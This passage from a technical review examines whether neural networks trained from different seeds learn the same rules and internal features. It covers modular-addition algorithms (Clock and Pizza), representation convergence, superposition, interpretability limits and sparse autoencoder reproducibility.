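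The scale compresses differences below 50 per cent because the researchers wanted to measure how well the models had learned the grammar. Some differences between rules could therefore look small. A model that guesses and one that always prefers the wrong sentence differ by only 0.07, although the second follows a definite rule. The study also used only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models would agree more.

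For a direct effect of size, the clearest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations forward. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 of them on four tasks, such as remembering a value during a delay or tracking a position from a series of movements. They compared the networks in three ways:

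- their weights, after allowing for reordered units;
- the way their activations changed over time;
- their responses to sequences twice as long as those in training.

Wider networks varied less on all three measures. Widening a network can also make it rely more on the random features it starts with, rather than learn new ones for the task. Huang and Rajan adjusted the training to keep this balance constant, so an engineer who only adds units might not get the same result. Harder tasks made the activations and the responses to longer sequences more alike, but made the weights differ more.

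### Do capable models share one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that models' internal representations, the patterns of activations that inputs produce, become more alike as models improve, even across different kinds of data. When they compared image models with language models, they found that larger models were more similar in which items they represented as close together and which as far apart. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

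The result depends on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose "cat" is at distance 1 from "tiger" and 2 from "dog" in one model, and at distances 1 and 10 in another. "Tiger" is the nearer neighbour in both models, but the distance to "dog" differs. Some measures count shared neighbours, while others compare the whole arrangement of points.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the trend could be an artefact. Larger models and models with more layers to compare can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared structure (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). Researchers can estimate this effect by shuffling which item in one model corresponds to which item in the other and measuring the similarity that remains. A correction of this kind largely removed the upward trend in whole-arrangement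 measures. The trend in shared neighbours remained, but the distances between those neighbours didn't become more alike.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this conclusion. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the highest similarity, and Shi and colleagues show that correcting this maximum can itself remove the trend. They consider it an open question whether whole arrangements converge. They extend the analysis to independently trained models and conclude that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across runs.

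Researchers also disagree about what the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured similarity may come from accidental correlations, and that a stronger hypothesis would require examining how a model uses its representations in a task. Most of the debate concerns models that differ in design or data, so it is only indirectly relevant to retraining one model with a new seed.

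Even perfect agreement between representations wouldn't establish that two models follow the same behavioural rule. The two-weight networks that learned "answer $x_1$" and "answer $x_2$" show why. Both networks pass the same pair of numbers, $(x_1,x_2)$, to the output, so every similarity measure would rate these representations as identical. The networks still give different answers to (1, 0), because they weight the two numbers differently. Likewise, two language models could both represent which words form a clause, while only one uses this information to choose the auxiliary. (Whether models that do give the same answers also compute them in the same way is a separate question.)

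Huang and Rajan observed a similar separation in trained networks. When they adjusted the training so that networks learned more task-specific features, activations changed over time in more similar ways across runs, but the networks' responses to longer sequences became more varied. Huang and Rajan suspect that the networks had fitted the training task too closely, which made them more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

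## Do networks that give the same answers compute them the same way?

To study how networks compute, separately from what they answer, researchers need a task with few enough inputs to try them all. Modular addition is the standard choice. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to $n-1$ and has to output the remainder after dividing their sum by the modulus, $n$. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

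Addition with a modulus of 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs. Two networks that get all of them right have the same behavioural rule, because there are no other inputs on which they could disagree. They can differ only internally. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that such networks can use quite different algorithms. Other researchers have since argued that these are really the same algorithm.

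### Numbers as angles

Each number enters the network as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. For each number, training sets a list of values (an embedding) that represents it inside the network. In many trained networks, part of the embedding places the numbers evenly around a circle, so the number $a$ has the coordinates $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, where $w$ is the angle between one number and the next.

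On an ordinary clock, $w$ is 30 degrees, but a circle can use $w=2\pi k/n$ for any whole number $k$, called the frequency. With modulus 12 and $k=5$, each number is 150 degrees past the previous one, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. Networks typically use several circles with different frequencies at once. They score every candidate answer $c$ and choose the one with the highest score.

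### The Clock algorithm

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found before Zhong's study, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb=\cos w(a+b),$$
$$\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb=\sin w(a+b).$$

The result is the point at angle $w(a+b)$. Nothing special is needed for the remainder, because an angle that passes 360 degrees comes round to where it started. The last step compares this point with the point for each candidate $c$, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The score is

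$$\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

The multiplication is the difficult step, since weighted sums and the function $\max(0,z)$ can only approximate it. An attention layer makes it easier because it calculates a weight for each position from the inputs and then multiplies the inputs by those weights.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm begins with the same circle but averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

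$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr).$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one straight line through the centre. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, which explains the name. A midpoint can be on either side of the centre, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. Doubling the midpoint's angle does this, because directions 180 degrees apart become 360 degrees apart and so coincide.

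Absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately. For any angle $t$, $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ differs from $\cos 2t$ by at most about 0.17. Subtracting the size of the midpoint's vertical coordinate from the size of its horizontal one therefore gives roughly $\cos w(a+b)$, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. Two hidden units can produce an absolute value, as they did in XOR network A. After comparison with each candidate, the score is

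$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The table shows the factor's effect on four pairs on an ordinary clock, all with the answer 0.

| Inputs | Their angles | Midpoint | Clock score for $c=0$ | Pizza score for $c=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 180°, 180° | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
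| 5 and 7 | 150°, 210° | (−0.87, 0) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 4 and 8 | 120°, 240° | (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 9 | 90°, 270° | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

For the inputs 3 and 9, the Clock scores are 1 for the candidate 0, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 11, and down to −1 for 6. The Pizza scores are zero for all twelve candidates, because the midpoint of 3 and 9 is at the centre, which lies on every line. The inputs 1 and 7 have the same midpoint but their answer is 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two answers.

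A Pizza network therefore needs more than one circle. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is often closer together on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factors on these circles are 0.03, 0.93 and 0.13, so the network can get the answer from the second circle.

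Extra circles of this kind don't rescue 3 and 9 on a twelve-hour clock. An odd frequency puts the two numbers opposite each other again, and an even one puts the candidates 0 and 6 in the same place, so they tie. The trained network contained a partial remedy that does work here. It takes the midpoint on a circle with twice the frequency, reverses the sign, and compares the result with the candidates on the original circle. This "accompanying pizza" contributes

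$$-\cos\bigl(w(a-b)\bigr)\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

which for 3 and 9 peaks at 0, as it should.

### Which networks used which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, to add numbers modulo 59. They mainly varied the "attention rate". The attention layer worked as usual at a rate of 1, always gave both inputs the same weight at a rate of 0, and mixed these two behaviors at rates in between. They also varied the networks' width from 32 to 512 and their depth from one to four layers.

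They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One compares how much a score changes when the first input's point moves slightly with how much it changes when the second's does. The effects are the same in the Pizza algorithm, which depends only on the average of the points, but generally differ in the Clock algorithm, which multiplies the points together. The other measures how much the correct answer's score depends on $a-b$, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula implies it should. When they kept only one circle of a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

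Networks with low attention rates learned Pizza and those with high rates learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width improves the ordinary layers more than it improves attention.

Many networks ran several copies of an algorithm at once. The Pizza network above got only 32.8 per cent of its answers right with one circle, more than 90 per cent with three, and all of them when the three accompanying circles were added. Networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others, but Zhong and colleagues inferred this from the gradual change in their measures and didn't check it by analysing the parts of such a network.

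Clock and Pizza aren't the only possibilities. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones placed the numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and the study doesn't establish how those networks add. Because the networks differed in layout as well as starting weights, these figures don't show how often a new seed alone would change the algorithm.

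### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the hidden layer doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how it does so in networks with constant attention. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and its outgoing weights favour answers at twice that angle. The layer adds up the contributions of all the units, much as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. With an unlimited number of units the sum would become an integral over all directions $\varphi$:

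$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\Bigl(0,\cos\bigl(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\bigr)\Bigr)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The network they examined most closely had 512 hidden units and four circles. Its sums differed from the exact integrals by 3 to 5 per cent.

They then looked at 151 networks with the same layout but different seeds, the relevant comparison for retraining. In 100 of them, every unit had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights, as the explanation requires, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. Most networks used three to five frequencies, and the selection was close to random. Modulus 59 allows 29 distinct frequencies, which gives 23,751 possible sets of four. For this layout, a network trained from a new seed usually follows the same procedure but uses different frequencies.

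However, the scores of these supposed Pizza networks matched the Clock formula ($R^2$ = 0.98) better than the Pizza formula ($R^2$ = 0.86), where 1 would be a perfect match. Yip and colleagues found that this happens because most units also respond, more weakly, at twice their main frequency. This second response adds a term with the same form as the accompanying pizza, which is strongest where the Pizza score fails. Zhong and colleagues' test on a single circle would leave this term out, which probably explains why their Pizza formula fitted so well. Someone who had only the scores might have classed these networks as Clock, although with constant attention they can't multiply their inputs the way the Clock algorithm does.

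### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits addition modulo 12 into two smaller problems, addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4. For 10 + 3, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 leaves a remainder of 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so that is the answer modulo 12.

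Circles can also group numbers by remainder. At frequency 4, each number is 120 degrees past the previous one, so all numbers with the same remainder after division by 3 share a point. At frequency 3, the step is 90 degrees, and numbers share a point if they have the same remainder after division by 4. A network that adds the Clock scores from these two circles applies the theorem.

A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split like this, but a looser version still works. On the circle with frequency 17, the numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours about 6 degrees apart, because $7\times17$ is one more than $2\times59$. A unit that responds to one of them responds almost as strongly to the next. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset (a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder). Each circle narrows the answer down to a run, and the runs from different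 circles overlap at the right answer. With the Clock formula, a candidate that is 7 too high scores 0.99 on this circle, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.62 at frequency 3 and 0.19 at frequency 44. Its total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

On this account, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. McCracken and colleagues compare them to programs that use different data structures to carry out breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a network of points.

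Their evidence comes from many layouts, moduli and training settings:

- They replaced the total entering each first-layer unit with a pair of simple waves, one for each input, and most networks kept their full accuracy.
- As the modulus grew, the number of frequencies in the networks grew roughly with its logarithm. They proved that about this many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the right answer a clear lead.
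- With modulus 66, networks of every type favoured frequencies that produce exact remainders.

The second finding supports the researchers' theory less than it seems to. The proof starts from a sum of cosines, which is the Clock score added up over several circles, so it would apply to any procedure that ends in that sum, whether or not remainders help explain that procedure. The preference at modulus 66 is more specific to the theory. Even there, networks often learned only one exact-remainder frequency alongside others that weren't exact, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of unit.

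Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, took the units tuned to one frequency, and plotted the totals entering them for every pair of inputs. The points formed a disc, as in a Pizza network, whereas the Clock description would put them on a circle. They also trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four types. Networks with trained attention and networks with constant attention had very similar patterns. A type that receives the two inputs side by side, without adding them first, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. They regard this as a version of the same solution, because the doughnut can be flattened into the disc.

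In their own statistics, the patterns differ slightly between the two attention types, but by well more than chance would explain. On Zhong and colleagues' first measure, the effect of moving each input's point, they rate the difference as very strong, although some individual networks of the two types are indistinguishable. They also found a few units in the trained-attention networks that respond directly to $a+b$, which a Pizza network's first layer doesn't provide. Trained attention therefore seems to do some of the Clock algorithm's multiplication, but much less than the original description implied.

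### Other operations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member changes nothing when combined with another, and each member has one that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another. The order matters, unlike in addition.

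Irreducible representations are the counterpart of frequencies in a general group. On a clock, a turn through the angle $wa$ can stand for the number $a$, and making one turn after another then stands for addition. A representation of a general group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations.

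*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, each hidden unit in a simplified network almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation. When the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter, the unit settles on the representation that is strongest in its random starting weights, and each representation is equally likely to be the strongest. The proof covers two-layer networks that square each hidden unit's total input and train on the complete table of answers.

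In a wide network of that kind, every frequency will end up in some unit, so two runs with different seeds differ mainly in which unit has which frequency. This is similar to the reordering of hidden units that left the XOR network unchanged. McCracken and colleagues likewise report that one-layer networks without a trained embedding learn all $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ frequencies, but that adding an embedding or another layer reduces these to a handful. They don't know why. In networks that learn only a handful, the seed affects which frequencies the whole network uses, and relabelling the units can't remove that difference.

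The representations a network selects vary between seeds. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this selection as an open problem, since researchers still learn which representations a network uses only after training it. The selection does have some order. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives that networks tend to learn representations with smaller matrices first. This tendency is slight when the network combines two members of a group and pronounced for longer sequences.

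### Choosing a level of description

Two networks from Yip and colleagues' 151 runs can share an algorithm if "algorithm" means averaging points and doubling the angle, but not if it also includes the frequencies they use. "It adds the numbers and takes the remainder" fits all the networks, but only restates their behaviour. A full list of weights would differ even between a network and a copy with its neurons reordered. A description between these two is useful if it lets us predict something we couldn't learn from the answers alone.

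The distinction between Clock and Pizza passed a test of this kind. Both networks answered every pair of inputs correctly until Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for inputs at particular distances from each other, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The remainder account can't predict this difference because it treats the two networks as the same, but it can predict roughly how many circles a network will need for an untested modulus.

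A finer level can matter even when the algorithm is the same. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 units in the first hidden layer to add with modulus 31. Under the standard method, some units received much larger gradients than others, and the rest gradually shrank under a penalty on large weights. The researchers then rescaled the gradients so that every unit's had the same size. To compare the results, they calculated an effective number of units,

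$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_j a_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the overall size of unit $j$'s outgoing weights. If two of four units have equal weights and the other two have none, this gives 2. It was about 154 for the standard networks and 254 for the rescaled ones, and it varied little between seeds.

Both kinds of network added angles on circles, and Sager and colleagues found no sign of the Pizza algorithm in either. Their accuracy on new pairs was close but not identical, at 99.8 per cent with standard training and 97.6 per cent with rescaling. The networks that used nearly all their units coped better when the researchers deleted units at random, but the others could be made smaller without failing. Those others also learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been idle. Anyone planning to compress or retrain these networks would need to know how many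 units they use, which can't be inferred from the algorithm alone.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, set a stricter standard by requiring a description to support a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. The proof also had to take less computation than trying every input. For 45 per cent of the networks that combine rearrangements of five items, proofs based on their description guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, three times faster than trying every input. Two earlier descriptions of such networks, which had seemed to conflict, yielded no useful guarantee. A description can therefore sound convincing and still leave out much of what makes a network accurate. Wu and colleagues' own description may also be incomplete for the more than half of networks where the guarantee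 fell short of 95 per cent.

The level of description also determines which findings about a network are likely to apply after retraining. An engineer who has studied one of Yip and colleagues' networks could reasonably expect a retrained copy to use a few circles and to double the angle of a midpoint. But a finding that a particular unit handles frequency 12 probably wouldn't apply to the copy, which might not use that frequency at all.

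## Why is a learned rule hard to read from the network?

Anyone can download Llama 3 8B, Meta's open language model, and look at each of its eight billion weights. With enough patience, they could also work out any of its outputs by hand, because every step is ordinary arithmetic. But they would still lack a description of those steps that is short enough to follow and uses concepts people understand. The search for such descriptions is called mechanistic interpretability. This has worked for XOR and modular addition because the networks were tiny and researchers knew what the inputs meant. Llama 3 8B has hundreds of thousands of hidden units, and nobody knows in advance what any of them does.

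### The loss measures only errors

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so a readable network and a tangled one can have exactly the same loss.

Suppose one layer has two units, and the activations (1, 0) mean "plural" and (0, 1) mean "past tense". The next layer multiplies the activations $h$ by its weights $W$. Now rotate the activations with a matrix $R$, and build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights:

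$$(WR^{-1})(Rh)=Wh.$$

After a rotation of 45 degrees, "plural" is (0.71, 0.71) and "past tense" is (−0.71, 0.71), so both units respond to both properties. Nothing changes from the next layer onwards, so the loss is the same as for the readable, unrotated version.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that applying a rotation to the hidden units would change the results, because these units apply a function such as $\max(0,z)$ to each total separately. Single hidden units are therefore more likely to mean something. By contrast, in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, no operation acts on units separately, and a property can lie along any direction.

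Engineers can change this when they design a network, for example by limiting how many weights or units take part in each computation. Most deployed models have no such limits.

### One answer depends on many units

Each component of a language model (one hidden unit or one channel of an attention layer) pushes the scores of possible next tokens up or down. The usual way to find the components behind a prediction is to rank them by the size of their push, ignoring its direction, and count how many make up most of the total. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applied this method to 18 models and counted between 3,000 and 200,000 components for a single prediction, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

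Oskin argues that the count is inflated because most of the components' effects cancel out. Suppose three components raise a token's score by 5, 3 and 2, while 50 others raise it by 0.5 each and another 50 lower it by 0.5 each. The net effect is 10. If we ignore direction, the effects add up to 60, and it takes 91 components to reach 90 per cent of that total. But it takes only the three large ones to reach 90 per cent of the net effect.

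This arithmetic alone doesn't justify leaving out the other 100 components, so Oskin also tested what happens without them. In his main model, which has the layout of GPT-2 small, 53 components accounted for 90 per cent of a typical prediction, and removing a particular 13 changed the answer. Eight components were enough to produce the original answer when he set all the others at that position in the text to zero, but eight chosen at random didn't produce it in any of 115 predictions.

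A single prediction may therefore depend directly on only a few components. But those components take their inputs from earlier layers, and Oskin found that a prediction draws on 1 to 3 per cent of a model in total, which is hundreds of components even in a small model. A list of the components used to predict one token also isn't a rule, because the next token may depend on different ones.

### One unit can serve several features

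Researchers often find units in a neural network that respond to several unrelated things. These are harder to interpret than units that respond to one feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve in an image network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one explanation, called superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.

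Two units are enough for three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The features might be French text, legal citations and computer code. The next layer checks for a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adding the products, and setting a negative total to zero.

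| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for French, law, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and law | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present, weaker when two are, and useless when all three are. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. Someone who looked only at unit 1 would see it react to French, law and code, and might conclude that it has no clear function.

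Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were common, but kept all five when features were rare enough, arranging their directions in a pentagon. Layers with thousands of units have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the features interfere less.

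Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which units responded to several features even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

### Some rules may have no short statement

Researchers who overcame all these obstacles might still find that the rule has no short description. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possible cases and $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Fewer than $2^{1000}$ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, so fewer than one rule in 16 million has a description that short in any given language.

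Trained networks are biased towards simple rules, so a short description is more likely than this figure suggests. But some tasks include details that a short description can't capture. "Add *-ed*" covers most English past tenses, but *went*, *bought* and *sang* need entries or small patterns of their own. A network that gets them all right has to store this information, and a complete description of its rule has to include it.

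Barez and colleagues think that translating a network into a simpler model that people can follow must leave something out. They add that nobody knows how much is lost, because measuring it would require understanding the original network.

### Asking the model how it did it

Language models can answer questions, so one could ask a model what rule it used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with what the researchers found inside the model.

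*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two paths that work in parallel when the model adds two numbers. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other determines its last digit. The paper describes one feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised table. Together, the two paths determine the answer. If the rough estimate allows anything from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

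When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its response described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This justifies the answer, 95, but it is not how the model computed it. A plausible reason is that the training text contains many human explanations of carrying and none of the model's own method. The model would then learn to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in training requires the explanation to match the computation.

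Anthropic compares models to people, who don't know in detail how their own brains work, even if they are neuroscientists. A model's reports about itself can still contain some information. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations, and the model sometimes detected it. In another experiment, models were no better at predicting the randomness of their own word choices than that of other models' choices. Researchers therefore have to treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis and check it against the model's activations.

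### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features. It takes a list of activations $h$ and computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}}.$$

The list $z$ is usually much longer than $h$ and has one number for each feature, giving that feature's strength. The function $\sigma$ ensures that no strength is negative. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a feature's direction, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, the sum of all the directions multiplied by their strengths. Training minimises

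$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping the total strength low. Engineers fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to match. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

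For the three features above, a successful autoencoder would turn the activations (−0.5, 0.87) into the strengths 0, 1, 0. A person or a language model then reads many passages where the second feature is active, notices that they are legal citations, and names the feature.

The names given to features can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Anyone who relied on the general feature to detect words starting with S would miss "short".

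### Different features from the same network

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network, so it has its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the seed matters. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, in the same order, and varied only the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 45 degrees) both times.

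For a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of about 33,000 features were shared. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of 131,000 features were shared. The table gives three pairs from the Pythia autoencoders, with their automatic descriptions shortened.

| Cosine | Feature in one autoencoder | Its partner in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" |
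| 0.75 | Percent signs after proportions or rates | Percent signs after a number |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | Characters inside longer words, often not English |

The feature for country names had a clear meaning and a good description, but the other autoencoder had nothing like it. Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders and still found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Frequently active features were more likely to be shared. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses.

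### Unstable features in a stable region

When a feature from one autoencoder does not appear in a second, the second may have missed something, or it may have described the same activations in another way. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction. They called a feature stable if that share was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent.

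About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. The average feature reappeared in roughly three quarters of the other autoencoders, much more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study. The two studies used different language models and autoencoder sizes, and Paulo and Belrose's test was stricter because it also compared input weights.

Individual unstable features mattered little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Even so, removing the unstable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

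But the directions of the unstable features from one seed lay in nearly the same region of the activation space as those from another. For example, one seed might give the three directions from the superposition example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might give directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other set, so no cosine exceeds 0.5, and the sets share no features under the 0.7 rule. Yet both sets can describe every point in the plane. The point (1, 0) is a single feature in the first set and the sum of two features in the second, and the reverse is true of (0.5, 0.87).

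If most activations lie along 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the sparsity penalty favours the set with those directions. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, nothing favours either set, and the seed determines which one is learned. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria in use single it out, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. When the activations are evenly spread, the plane is identifiable but the features aren't.

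Gerasimov and colleagues tested this account on artificial activations with 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a plane within a 32-dimensional space. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that crowding features into a small region is enough to cause instability, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

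With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first but then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens of text.

### Attempts to make features reproducible

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard one, with far fewer unstable features.
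- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. Among features that were still in use, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.
- Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes the language model together with its autoencoder and forces the feature directions towards right angles. This improves identifiability, but it changes the model that researchers wanted to explain.

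The improvement from the weight penalty is smaller than it looks. Most features collapsed to zero, and in one comparison the number still in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 shared features, compared with fewer than 330 before. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller autoencoder would have had much the same effect. The surviving features were more useful for steering the model, though. Among features with a valid description, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations changed the text in the expected way 13 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent.

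Another approach is to predict from a single training run which features would recur in other runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with six statistics. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they rank the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activity alone. Stability also depended heavily on how many features the autoencoder used at a time. About 64 per cent of features were stable when it used 64, and almost none were when it used 256.

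Measuring stability also reveals a problem that can't be seen from description scores alone. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The automatic descriptions of many features still scored highly, but hardly any of those features recurred with a new seed.

### Many explanations of one XOR network

Sparse autoencoders are approximate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether exact methods give a single answer, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

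The researchers first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output and still compute XOR without error when everything else is deleted. They tested every possible part and found 85 circuits. For each one, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates always agreed with the activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 such readings.

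An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two readings. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1:

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=2-a-b,\qquad \text{output}=1-2\max(0,h_1-h_2)-2\max(0,h_2-h_1).$$

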